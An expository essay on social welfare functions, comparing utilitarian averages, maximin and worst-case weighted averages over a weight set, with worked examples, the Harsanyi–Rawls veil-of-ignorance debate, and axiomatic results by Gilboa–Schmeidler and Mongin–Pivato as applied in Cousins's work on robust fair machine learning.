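# Utilitarian, Gini and power-mean welfare functions as answers to worst-case problems, and what each implies about fairness

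## Welfare functions and the choice made in ignorance of one's place

A social welfare function turns a list of people's utilities into a single number, which economists and philosophers use to rank possible societies from better to worse. Abram Bergson introduced the idea into economics in 1938, and Paul Samuelson developed it in the following decade. The best-known function, which utilitarians recommend, is the sum or average of everyone's utility. Another is the utility of the worst-off person. Some functions mix these two. The Gini function gives people more weight the lower they rank in utility, and the power means are a family of functions that includes the geometric mean.

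People usually defend one of these rules by arguing for the view of distributive justice behind it, or by listing principles that no other rule satisfies. A less direct defence supposes that a planner does not know how much each person's utility ought to count, or which person she will turn out to be, and wants the best result she can be sure of. Depending on what she doesn't know, this can yield the average, the minimum or many rules in between. The computer scientist Cyrus Cousins derives several of the classical rules in this way in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024). It is harder to say whether such a derivation gives anyone a reason to adopt the rule, and the answer depends on what the rules assume to begin with.

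### Utility vectors and comparisons between people

Write s = (s₁, …, sₙ) for the utilities of the n people in some possible society. This list is a utility vector. Two of them, with three people each, will serve as examples throughout:

A = (1, 4, 16) and B = (2, 5, 9).

The average is 7 in A and 5.33 in B, so a planner who goes by the average picks A. The minimum is 1 in A and 2 in B, so a planner who goes by the worst-off person picks B. Moving from A to B, two of the three people gain one unit each and the third loses seven. The sum ranks A and B the same way as the average, since the two differ only when the number of people varies, as Mongin and Pivato note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*.

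A utility vector contains no information about rights, or about how the third person came by his 16. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call a ranking "welfarist" if it depends only on utilities, and they give three conditions that together imply such a ranking. The rule must rank the options for every logically possible assignment of utilities. It must treat two options as equally good whenever each person is equally well off in both. And its ranking of two options may depend only on the utilities in those two. The second condition matters most. Blackorby and Bossert defend it by arguing that a social change that benefits nobody is an empty gesture. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks rights matter apart from their effects on well-being, and for her a welfare function can capture at most one part of justice.

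The numbers must also mean the same thing for different people. Suppose we could stretch or shift each person's utility scale independently. Doing so would change nobody's life, but it could change which option a welfare function favours. If we divide the third person's utilities by ten, A becomes (1, 4, 1.6) and B becomes (2, 5, 0.9), so the average now favours B. If we instead add ten to the first two people's utilities, A becomes (11, 14, 16) and B becomes (12, 15, 9), so the minimum now favours A.

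Without comparisons between people, no ranking of utility vectors both treats people alike and prefers a society in which everybody is better off. Blackorby and Bossert state this general result, which descends from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose there are two people. Treating them alike makes (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally good. Because each person's scale is private, we may relabel the first person's 1 and 2 as 1 and 5, and the second person's 2 and 1 as 3 and 0, so (1, 3) must be as good as (5, 0). We may instead relabel the first person's 1 and 2 as 2 and 5, and the second person's 2 and 1 as 4 and 0, so (2, 4) must also be as good as (5, 0). So (1, 3) is as good as (2, 4), although both people are better off in (2, 4).

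To apply the minimum, one has to compare levels of utility to find who is worst off. Applying the average requires comparing gains and losses, to know that the third person's loss of seven in moving from A to B outweighs two gains of one. If every utility is replaced by its logarithm, the order of the levels stays the same, so the minimum still favours B. But the average now favours B too, because the logarithms add up to 4.16 in A and 4.50 in B. A defender of the average therefore needs a stronger account of how to measure utility than a defender of the minimum does.

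It is not obvious where comparable numbers would come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, the same formalism can use resources, opportunities or capabilities instead of felt satisfaction, and these may be easier to compare. Some economists avoid utility comparisons altogether and use more information about people's preferences. Before moving goods from Jones to Smith, for instance, they ask whether both think Jones has the better bundle. This approach gives up the third of Blackorby and Bossert's conditions, because the ranking of two options now also depends on how people view other options. The worst-case derivations instead start from numbers that people share.

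### Six principles

Most arguments about welfare functions appeal to a few principles. The least controversial is *monotonicity*, the principle that a society is better if someone has more utility and nobody has less, so (2, 4, 16) is better than (1, 4, 16). The minimum violates monotonicity because it ranks (1, 4, 16) and (1, 5, 16) as equal. It satisfies only the weaker principle that a society is better when everyone gains. Philosophers who dislike this result often switch to leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

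*Anonymity* means that names do not matter: (16, 1, 4) is exactly as good as (1, 4, 16).

The *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, says that taking some utility from a better-off person and giving the same amount to a worse-off one, without reversing which of the two is ahead, must raise welfare, or on a weaker reading must not lower it. Moving two units from the third person to the first turns A into (3, 4, 14). The average stays at 7, so it satisfies only the weaker reading. The minimum rises, but it would not if the units went to the second person instead, so it too satisfies only the weaker reading. The computer scientists Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) adopt the strict reading in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*.

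The principle is easy to confuse with a claim about money. Suppose the utilities in A are the square roots of incomes of 1, 16 and 256. Moving 15 units of income from the richest person to the poorest changes the incomes to 16, 16 and 241 and raises average utility from 7 to about 7.84. A utilitarian approves of this transfer because extra income adds less utility for the rich than for the poor, but she does not object to unequal utilities as such.

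The next two principles concern the utility scale. Under *translation invariance*, adding the same amount to everyone's utility never changes a ranking, so whoever prefers B to A must also prefer (12, 15, 19) to (11, 14, 26). Multiplying the utilities together violates this principle. The product ranks B above A, by 90 to 64, but once everyone has ten more it ranks A above B, by 4,004 to 3,420. Under *scale invariance*, multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes a ranking, so whoever prefers B to A must also prefer (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.1, 0.4, 1.6). The product satisfies this principle, but the sum of −e^(−s) over all people does not. That sum is −0.39 for A and −0.14 for B, which ranks B higher. After all utilities are divided by ten, it is −1.78 for A and −1.83 for B, which ranks A higher. Which invariance one wants depends on what the numbers measure. If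 zero marks something real, such as a life barely worth living, there is less reason to require translation invariance.

*Separability* means that people whose utility is the same in both options do not affect how the options rank. The minimum is not separable. Between (2, 5, 9) and (3, 3, 9), it ranks the second option higher, but if the third person has 1 instead of 9 in both, the minimum is 1 either way and the options tie. The sum is one unit higher in the first option whatever the third person has in both.

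Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem of Eric Maskin's for societies of at least three people. A continuous ranking that satisfies monotonicity in its full form, anonymity, separability and both invariances must rank by the sum of utilities. A planner who drops only scale invariance can use the exponential rule above and its relatives. If she drops translation invariance instead, then for positive utilities she gets a one-parameter family that contains both the sum and the product, as Heidari and colleagues set out.

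Someone who accepts separability because it simplifies formulas, as economists often do, may be rejecting egalitarianism without noticing. Derek Parfit distinguished people who care about equality, and so about how one person stands relative to another, from people who want to give priority to the badly off because of how badly off they are in absolute terms. On the usual reading, priority fits a separable rule, in which each person's utility enters through its own term and an extra unit counts for less the more that person already has. If caring about equality means caring about relative position, no separable rule can express it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still dispute how much Parfit's distinction matters.

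### Not knowing who one will be

Anonymity requires a rule to ignore people's names, and the veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which a person has no reason to consider them. She must choose between A and B, knowing that she will live in the one she chooses but not whether she will have the lowest, middle or highest place.

Mongin and Pivato explain the appeal of choosing in ignorance with the example of a poor man who recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. Nobody else can tell whether he has set his own interests aside. If he did not know his income, or anything else about himself that might sway him, we could call his answer impartial even if he had thought only of himself. The argument therefore doesn't have to assume good character, and it can start from few moral premises. The idea of an impartial standpoint is much older than the veil of ignorance.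 David Hume wrote of a "judicious spectator" and Adam Smith of an impartial one, and the economists Abba Lerner and William Vickrey came close to the modern version in the 1940s.

The two most famous users of the idea derived different rules from it. The economist John Harsanyi, in papers of 1953 and 1955, gave the chooser an equal chance of being each person and let her maximise her expected utility. This yields the utilitarian average, so she chooses A. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave her no probabilities and argued that, with so much at stake, she should judge each option by the worst place she might occupy, which yields the maximin rule and leads her to choose B.

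They also disagreed about how much to hide from the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls Harsanyi's veil thin and Rawls's thick. Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances, and doesn't know only which person she is. Rawls's parties know general facts of economics and psychology, but they know nothing particular about their society, its history or its wealth, and they do not know their own values. They compare shares of "primary goods" such as liberties, opportunities and income, rather than utilities. Rawls wanted a thick veil because institutions partly shape people's desires. If people in a segregated society have racist preferences, a chooser who gives equal consideration to all preferences must include the racist ones.

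A welfare function requires the thin veil, because the chooser must know the utility vectors. The maximin rule that economists use is therefore related to Rawls's principle but different from it, and his objection about where the utilities came from can be raised against any rule derived from a thin veil.

The veil also does not supply the comparisons between people that the impossibility result showed to be necessary. To choose between A and B, the chooser has to judge whether it is better to be the second person in A, with that person's tastes, than the first person in B, with the first person's tastes, and this is itself a comparison of two people's well-being. Mongin and Pivato doubt that empathy reaches far enough for such judgments. Alice can take on some of what made Cleopatra or Shakespeare who they were, but presumably not all of it, and they think no existing solution has prevailed.

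Heidari and colleagues apply the thought experiment to machine learning by asking an engineer who is choosing between predictive models to imagine being one of the people the model will make decisions about, without knowing which. In their example, one model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model scores better on a measure of equality. Heidari and colleagues think a sensible person behind the veil would choose the second, because four people gain noticeably and the fifth loses very little. The first model is also better under a strict maximin rule, because its worst-off person gets 0.8 rather than 0.78.

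### What "robust" means

In these derivations, a choice is robust if it does well in the worst case among the possibilities the chooser cannot rule out. She works out how each option would fare under each possibility, then picks the option whose worst result is highest. Rawls's chooser reasons this way about her own place in society.

Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and of uncertainty when they are not, as in a horse race, though many argue that a rational person bets on horses as if she knew the probabilities. They speak of ambiguity when a chooser has a range of probabilities in mind and cannot settle on one. Harsanyi's chooser faces risk. Her chance of each place is exactly one in three, so there is no range of probabilities over which to take a worst case. Widening the range to include every possibility puts her in the position of Rawls's chooser.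 In Cousins's treatment, where an adversary assigns the place, the average and the minimum are therefore two ends of one spectrum.

Besides her own identity, a planner may not know how much weight each person should get, either because she is torn between moral views or because she does not know how many people each entry in the vector stands for. With equal weights, A has the higher weighted average. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 2.8 in A and 3 in B. If she cannot rule out either set of weights, B has the higher worst-case average.

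She may also be unsure of people's capacity to benefit. The third person might get only a quarter of the utility she had supposed, which would make A (1, 4, 4) and B (2, 5, 2.25) and give B a slightly higher average, 3.08 against 3. The outcome of a policy may also be uncertain. A reform that aims at A might produce (1, 2, 3) in a recession, while B would result if the planner left things alone.

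In all these cases caution leads to B, the more equal society. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* treats robustness and fairness as related but distinct, and the doubt about capacities illustrates the difference. A planner who switches to B because of that doubt is worried that she has overestimated the third person's capacity, and she need not care about the first person any more than before.

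## The worst case over a set of weights

### A game with two moves

A planner who cannot rule out either of two weight vectors can compare societies by the lower of the two weighted averages. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins generalises this comparison into a game. The planner moves first and picks a society, that is, a utility vector s from among the feasible ones. An adversary sees her choice and picks a weight vector w from a weight set W, which both of them know. The planner then receives

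w·s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

and the adversary receives the same amount with a minus sign. He will therefore pick whichever w in W makes the weighted average lowest. Knowing this, she picks the society whose lowest weighted average is highest, so her social welfare function is the worst-case value:

V(s) = the minimum of w·s over all w in W.

In the story behind the game, a Dæmon builds a world and an Angel then decides who the Dæmon will be in it. An Angel who may choose anyone will choose the worst-off person. Cousins weakens the Angel by making him choose from W, a set of probability distributions over people. The Angel stands for what the planner doesn't know. She may think that there is one correct weight vector and know only that it lies in W. Or she may think that there is no correct one and want a guarantee that holds for every vector in W, like a developer who trains a model once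 and deploys it in regions with different populations. In both cases, V(s) is the highest value she can guarantee for s if she knows only W.

Suppose that W contains every weight vector that gives each of three people a weight between 1/6 and 2/3. In A = (1, 4, 16), the adversary wants as much weight as possible on the first person. He must leave 1/6 for each of the other two, so he gives her 2/3, and the planner receives

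2/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 16 = 4.

In B = (2, 5, 9) the same weights give about 3.67. The planner picks A, although A's worst-off person has less than B's. If we lower the smallest permitted weight from 1/6 to 0.1 and let the largest rise to 0.8, the adversary can again use the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). B then scores 3 and A scores 2.8, so the planner picks B. The choice switches when the smallest permitted weight is 1/8, where both societies score 3.25.

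### Who moves first

The adversary gains nothing by picking his weights at random. Suppose he tosses a coin to choose between (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). In A, these give the planner 4 and 5.5, so she can expect 4.75, but she would get only 4 if he chose the first. An average is never below the smallest number in it, and because he moves second, he can see which weights give her the least.

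For the same reason, adding weighted averages of weight vectors already in W does not change V. W together with all such averages is called the convex hull of W. The set in the example is the convex hull of three vectors, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and the two others that put 2/3 on a different person. The worst case for A is therefore the smallest of its values under these three vectors, which are 4, 5.5 and 11.5.

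Randomising can help a player who moves first. Suppose a society has two people, the planner chooses between utilities of (1, 16) and (16, 1), and the adversary puts all the weight on one person. The planner gets 1 if she moves first and 16 if the adversary has to name a person first. If she moves first but tosses a fair coin to choose, each person's expected utility is 8.5, so she gets 8.5 whatever the adversary does. This assumes, as Cousins does, that he knows she will toss a coin but not how it lands. If he could see the result before choosing, he would hold her to 1 again. If he moves first but may randomise, he can give each person a weight of 1/2, which also holds her to 8.5. The order of play therefore makes no difference once both can randomise.

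Cousins obtains the general result from a minimax theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed if it includes its boundary. If the feasible utility vectors form a convex set, and W is convex and closed, the value of the game is the same whoever moves first. Without convexity, moving second is never worse and may be better.

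When the order of moves makes no difference and each player has a best move, there is a weight vector w* that the adversary could announce in advance without doing any worse. The planner's cautious choice is then also one of the choices that maximise w*·s, so an onlooker who saw only that decision could not tell her from a utilitarian who gives people unequal weights. He could find out only by changing the options, because her worst-case weights may change with them, while the utilitarian's stay fixed.

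### From the urn to the society

Economists knew this kind of function, which they call "min-of-means", long before it appeared in machine learning. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, used it to explain Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, red or black, in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by betting on a colour tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn whose contents they know. No single probability explains this, because red and black cannot both have a chance below one half. Suppose someone thinks the share of black balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, and judges each bet by its worst case. For her, a bet on either colour is worth $40 with the unknown urn and $50 with the known one.

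If we replace states of the world with the people in a society, and winnings with utilities, the same rule becomes a social welfare function. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced it to the measurement of inequality in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997). Much of the earlier literature had used rules, such as the Gini function and the minimum, whose weights stay fixed as long as people's ranking stays the same. That family was too narrow for policies with uncertain results. Cousins cites neither this paper nor the theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler, although the constrained game leads to the same function.

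### Six axioms and a theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) also showed exactly which rankings come from a worst case over a set of weights. *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* (Mongin and Pivato, 2021) adapts their theorem to societies. Its vectors list people's resources rather than their utilities, which affects how plausible some of the axioms are but doesn't change the mathematics. A ranking has to satisfy six axioms.

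- A1: It ranks any two vectors, and it is transitive.
- A2: It is continuous, so if s is better than t, any vector close enough to s is also better than t, and s is better than any vector close enough to t.
- A3: If nobody has less in s than in t, then s is at least as good as t. If everybody has more, s is better.
- A4: It is scale invariant, so doubling everyone's amount, for instance, changes nothing.
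- A5: It is translation invariant, so giving everyone ten more changes nothing either.
- A6: If s and t are equally good, then any mixture of them is at least as good as either. An equal mixture, for instance, gives each person the average of what she has in s and what she has in t.

Continuity excludes leximin, the tie-breaking version of the minimum, because leximin's ranking can jump. It ranks (1, 5, 16) above (1, 4, 16), but giving the worst-off person in (1, 4, 16) any extra utility, however little, reverses the order. According to Mongin and Pivato, choosing between the plain minimum and leximin generally means choosing between continuity and the full form of monotonicity.

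In defence of A4, Mongin and Pivato argue that it should not matter whether we count in euros or dollars, or compare hourly wages or yearly incomes. They take A5 to express a concern with relative rather than absolute deprivation. What people regard as abject poverty has changed greatly in two hundred years, and under A5 the ranking of two distributions doesn't depend on where a society draws the poverty line. But they admit that neither axiom is beyond question, since a large addition to everyone's resources could perhaps reverse our ranking. If everyone in A and B had 100 more, the extra unit that the worst-off person has in B might well seem trivial compared with the seven units that the third person loses. The defence of A4 is also about money, so it doesn't settle whether utilities have a natural zero or a natural unit.

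Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, assume scale invariance but note that it may cause trouble when people need some minimum to subsist. Suppose the numbers are incomes and nobody can live on less than 2. One might reasonably prefer (3, 6, 9) to (4, 4, 4) but prefer (2, 2, 2) to (1.5, 3, 4.5), because the person with 1.5 starves. A4 does not allow this pair of preferences, since the second comparison is the first with every income halved.

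Someone who finds such cases persuasive could let the set of weights depend on the overall level of welfare, as *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) does, and still take the worst case over that set. A planner might, for example, let the smallest weight be 0.1 when welfare is around 3 and raise it to 1/6 when welfare is around 14. She would then choose B over A, but A over B once everyone had ten more. This reversal cannot happen with a fixed W. A fixed W also cannot produce any power mean except the average and the minimum, because the others violate A5.

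The concern for equality comes from A6. Suppose the ranking is anonymous, so that A is as good as its mirror image (16, 4, 1). Under A6, an equal mixture of the two, (8.5, 4, 8.5), is then at least as good as A. In Mongin and Pivato's social reading of the axiom, mixing two equally good distributions smooths out some of the inequalities in them. For anonymous rankings, A6 implies the weaker version of the Pigou–Dalton principle. For example, the transfer that turns A into (3, 4, 14) produces a mixture of 13/15 of A and 2/15 of its mirror image, and any other transfer that the principle covers produces a mixture of the same kind.

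Gilboa and Schmeidler had a different motive for A6. Someone who doesn't know the probabilities may want to hedge by mixing two equally attractive bets. It is less clear that a society should have this attitude. Gajdos and Maurin see no obvious reason why preferences over uncertain outcomes should always satisfy the condition.

The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all six axioms if and only if it goes by the minimum of w·s over some closed, convex weight set W. Each of these rankings has only one such W.

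It is easy to check that a worst-case rule satisfies the axioms. The converse is more surprising, because the axioms involve neither weights nor an adversary. The proof starts by defining V(s), for each society s, as the level c at which a society where everyone has c is exactly as good as s. A1, A2 and A3 ensure that there is exactly one such level. In the running example V(A) is 4, so A is as good as a society in which all three people have 4. Doubling everyone's utility doubles V (by A4), and giving everyone ten more adds ten to V (by A5). If two societies have the same V, any mixture of them has at least that V (by A6). If they don't, we can raise everyone in the worse society by the same amount until they do, apply A6, and then subtract what this added to the mixture. V is therefore concave, which means that V of a mixture of two societies is never lower than the same mixture of their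 values.

A concave function is the minimum of all the linear functions that touch it from above. Because of A4, the ones that touch V have no constant term, so each has the form w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. A3 makes the coefficients nonnegative, and A5 makes them add up to one. Each list of coefficients is therefore a weight vector, and W is the set of these vectors.

The adversary is therefore a result of the proof, not an assumption. A planner who has never wondered which person she might be, but whose judgments satisfy the six axioms, ranks societies as if she were playing Cousins's game with one particular W. Mongin and Pivato accept two interpretations of the weights. For a chooser behind the veil of ignorance, the weights are probabilities, and the axioms are conditions of rational choice under uncertainty. For an observer who knows everyone's place, the weights are how much each person counts,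 and the axioms define what she means by egalitarianism. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, take the second view and treat the size of the set as a measure of how averse an observer is to inequality. We cannot tell from the rule itself which interpretation the planner has in mind, but anyone who rejects one of the axioms has a reason to reject the worst-case rule under either interpretation.

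### Reading the weights off a planner's judgments

Since W is unique, one can work it out from the planner's rankings. If everyone starts with the same utility, giving the first person one more unit raises V by her smallest weight in W, and taking one unit from her lowers V by her largest. If her weights range from 1/6 to 2/3, a one-unit gain to her alone is as good as a gain of 1/6 for everybody, while a one-unit loss to her alone is as bad as a loss of 2/3 for everybody.

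This lets us interpret W quite directly in terms of fairness. Suppose three people are equally well off and a policy would take one unit from one of them and benefit another. A planner with this W accepts the policy only if the other person gains at least four units. A planner who goes by the average accepts it if the gain at least matches the loss, and one who goes by the minimum refuses it however large the gain.

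Comparisons between equal and unequal societies are enough to determine W, though questions about a single person's gains and losses are not always enough. If two planners have different closed convex sets, one of the sets contains a weight vector w that the other doesn't. By a standard result in geometry, there is then some utility vector y for which w·y is lower than any weighted average that the other set allows. The two planners therefore put different values on y, and they disagree about whether y is better than an equal society whose level lies between those values. For example, the planner whose smallest weight is 1/6 values A at 4, so she prefers it to a society where everyone has 3. The planner whose smallest weight is 0.1 values A at only 2.8, so he prefers the equal society.

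The set of weights is unique only if it must be closed and convex, because two different sets with the same convex hull give the same function. Cousins proves a corresponding result for several classical welfare functions, including the average and the minimum. If the worst-case value over W equals the function for every utility vector, then W must have the same convex hull as the set from which he derives the function.

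### Treating people alike

The six axioms do not require the planner to be impartial. If W contains only the vector (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the resulting rule satisfies all six, but it counts the first person eight times as much as anyone else, whether she is rich or poor. Under this rule, A is worth 2.8 and its mirror image is worth 13.3.

Anonymity requires these two values to be equal. Swapping two people's utilities has the same effect on w·s as swapping their weights, so relabeling the people in W does not change an anonymous ranking. By uniqueness, W must also stay the same. If it contains (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), it must also contain (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). This is the right requirement when each entry in the utility vector stands for one person. When the entries stand for groups of different sizes, as they often do in machine learning, treating individuals alike may require giving the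 groups different weights.

Averaging a weight vector with all its relabellings gives equal weights. Every convex W that satisfies anonymity therefore contains the equal weights, so the worst-case value of a society is never higher than its average utility. Gajdos and Maurin describe this kind of symmetry as a requirement of impartiality and point out that equal weights are the only single weight vector that satisfies it. An impartial planner whose W has just one member must therefore be a utilitarian.

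### Larger sets and more equality

A planner becomes more egalitarian as the weight set W grows. If we leave aside uncertainty about a policy's effects, Mongin and Pivato's definition is that rule A is at least as egalitarian as rule B if, whenever B ranks an equal society at least as high as some society s, A does too. They prove that this holds exactly when A's weight set contains B's. It is also equivalent to A never giving any society a higher value than B does.

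One half of the proof is simple. If everyone in a society has c, every weighted average is c, so enlarging W doesn't change the society's value. Enlarging W can lower the value of an unequal society, because the adversary has more weight vectors to choose from, but it can never raise it. So an equal society can never fall relative to an unequal one. The other half uses the same geometric fact as the proof of uniqueness.

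The minimum is then the most egalitarian rule, since its W contains every weight vector, and the average is the least egalitarian of the anonymous rules. This is much of the appeal for Mongin and Pivato, who think that Rawls and Harsanyi drew too sharp a contrast between maximin and utilitarianism in the 1970s, and that a weight set of intermediate size lets a planner choose an intermediate degree of caution or egalitarianism.

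The degrees don't form a single scale, however. Suppose W is the convex hull of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and its relabellings, so that V is the average of the two lowest utilities. Under this rule, A is worth 2.5 and (0, 6, 6) is worth 3. Under the rule from the running example, they are worth 4 and 2 respectively. So neither set of weights contains the other, and neither rule is at least as egalitarian as the other.

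The definition also depends on using complete equality as the benchmark. The minimum counts as more egalitarian than the average of the two lowest utilities because its W is larger. Yet moving two units in A from the third person to the second leaves the minimum unchanged, while it raises the average of the two lowest from 2.5 to 3.5.

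## The average, the minimum and the mixture of the two

### One weight vector

If the weight set W contains only one weight vector, the adversary has no choice to make, and the worst-case value is a weighted average of utilities. If that vector gives everybody the same weight, the value is the utilitarian average. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, a single weight vector is the case with no robustness. Anyone who wants to derive the utilitarian rule from ignorance therefore has to explain why a planner who doesn't know who she will be should be so sure of the weights.

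In his explanation, which he sketched in 1953 and stated as a theorem in 1977, Harsanyi imagines an impartial observer who compares lotteries over lives, such as being the first person in A or the third person in B. He assumes that her preferences among these lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. We can therefore assign a number to each life so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Suppose the numbers for the three lives in A are 1, 4 and 16. Then she is indifferent between being the second person for certain and a lottery with a one-in-five chance of being the third person and a four-in-five chance of being the first, because 1/5 × 16 + 4/5 × 1 = 4.

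Harsanyi also assumes that the observer accepts each person's tastes. If she were sure to be the second person, she would rank the options exactly as that person does. This "principle of acceptance" rests on the same individualism as the view that society should follow its members when they all agree, and Mongin and Pivato think the principle is arguably the weaker of the two.

The last premise is that she judges a society by imagining an equal chance of being each of its members. For A, her expected number is

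1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 16 = 7,

and for B it is 5.33. In general, she ranks societies by the average of the numbers.

The argument's comparisons between people come from the observer's own preferences. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi turns every comparison between two people into a comparison between two lives that one observer might lead. The argument is therefore open to doubts about how far she can empathize with others.

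### Are the chances equal?

The observer has no information about who she will be, which is not obviously the same as knowing that she has one chance in three of being each person. Harsanyi gets from the first to the second with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle has been disputed for almost as long as it has existed. *The ignorant observer* (Gajdos and Kandil 2008) argues that treating complete ignorance like a fair lottery reflects a psychological attitude, neutrality towards uncertainty, that rationality does not require. People who prefer to bet on Ellsberg's urn with known proportions of colours over his urn with unknown proportions do not have this attitude.

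A utilitarian could keep the equal weights and say they express a moral conviction that everyone counts equally. But Mongin and Pivato think this defeats the purpose of the construction, which was supposed to rely on as few moral premises as possible.

Or he could let the observer form her own probabilities, as someone betting on a horse race does. W would still contain one weight vector, but it might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and then she would prefer B. Another observer with different probabilities might prefer A. Each possible observer would have her own welfare function, and the argument gives no reason to choose one observer's over another's.

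### What is the average an average of?

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi's numbers may not measure well-being. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500, and that her von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers for $0, $500 and $1,000 are 0, 4 and 9. These numbers represent only her preferences between lotteries. If we read them as measures of well-being, the second $500 seems to add more than the first, since 5 is more than 4. But we could represent the same preferences by the square root of each lottery's expected number. The three sums would then get 0, 2 and 3, and the first $500 would seem to add more. We can't tell from her choices between lotteries which set of numbers, if either, measures how well off she is.

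Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate why this matters for societies too by supposing that each person's well-being is the cube of the number that the lotteries assign. The numbers are (2, 5, 9) in society B and (5, 6, 6) in another society. The observer chooses the second because its numbers add up to 17, while B's add up to 16. Yet total well-being is 862 in B and only 557 in the other. She is maximising the sum of the cube roots of well-being, whereas someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would choose B.

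Mongin and Pivato separate two claims that critics tend to confuse. The first is that the axioms don't prove that the numbers measure well-being, which is correct as a point of logic. The second is that the numbers don't measure well-being, which needs a separate argument. Later theorems add premises that would give the numbers the meaning a utilitarian needs, and one can accept or reject those premises on their merits. Harsanyi's three premises yield an average, but he needs a fourth to establish that it is an average of well-being.

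### Diamond's coin

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection would remain even if everyone agreed about measurement. Suppose a planner can give one unit of utility to one of two people. The result is (1, 0) if she gives it to the first and (0, 1) if she gives it to the second. She could also toss a fair coin, which gives each of them an expected utility of ½. The average is ½ in all three cases, so a utilitarian has no preference among them. Many people would say the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both people a chance.

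Diamond was criticising a different argument of Harsanyi's, the social aggregation theorem of 1955, which uses no veil of ignorance. Harsanyi assumes that society's preferences and each individual's preferences over lotteries all satisfy the expected utility axioms, and that society follows its members whenever they all agree. Society must then maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, though the weights need not be equal. According to Gajdos and Kandil, Diamond's criticism applies equally to the impartial observer.

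The observer can't prefer the coin because both options give her an even chance of 1 or 0. If the first person is certain to get the unit, she has an even chance of being that person. If the coin decides, she has an even chance of getting the unit whoever she turns out to be. Under Harsanyi's axioms, she must treat a chance about who she is the same as an equal chance about what happens to her. Grant, Kajii, Polak and Safra drop this requirement. In their model, an observer who would rather face chances about what happens to her than chances about who she is adds up concave functions of people's utilities instead of the utilities themselves. Gajdos and Kandil concede that this is a deeper answer to Diamond than their own.

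A utilitarian might reply that once the coin has landed, one person has the unit and the other has nothing, just as before. This reply has some force if each person has only a half chance of getting the unit, but none if the planner can split it and give each person ½ for certain. A utilitarian is still indifferent between that split and giving one person the whole unit. For him, fairness means only counting each unit the same, whoever receives it.

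### Every weight vector

At the other extreme, W contains every weight vector. The adversary then puts all the weight on the worst-off person, so the worst-case value is the minimum.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that the maximin rule is rational only in unusual circumstances, and that his parties behind the veil are in them. They have no sound basis for estimating how likely they are to be any particular person, since the veil hides even their society's history and wealth. His principles guarantee them a satisfactory life, and they care little about what they might gain beyond it. Other principles could have results that they would find intolerable. For example, a society that maximised average utility might take away some people's liberty if others benefited enough. Rawls thought that relying on expected utility would mean gambling on the principles that govern society's most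 basic institutions.

To apply these reasons to A and B, we need to know the utility at which a life becomes tolerable, which the utility vectors don't include. If it is 0.5, even the worst place in A is tolerable, and the chooser may reasonably want a chance at 16. If it is 1.5, the case for B is much stronger. The lack of probabilities alone does not justify Rawls's use of the minimum.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there and the plane might crash. Because the worst possible outcome of taking the Chicago job is death, a follower of the maximin rule would stay in New York.

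Rawls could say that this traveller isn't in the unusual circumstances he described, because she knows roughly how rarely planes crash and cares a great deal about having the better job. But Harsanyi also thought the rule was irrational behind the veil. Anyone who uses it there acts as if she were certain, or almost certain, to end up as the worst-off person, and he saw no justification for giving that outcome such a high probability. A follower of Rawls will reply, correctly, that she has assigned no probability at all, but this does not yet explain why the worst position should decide her choice when there may be millions of others.

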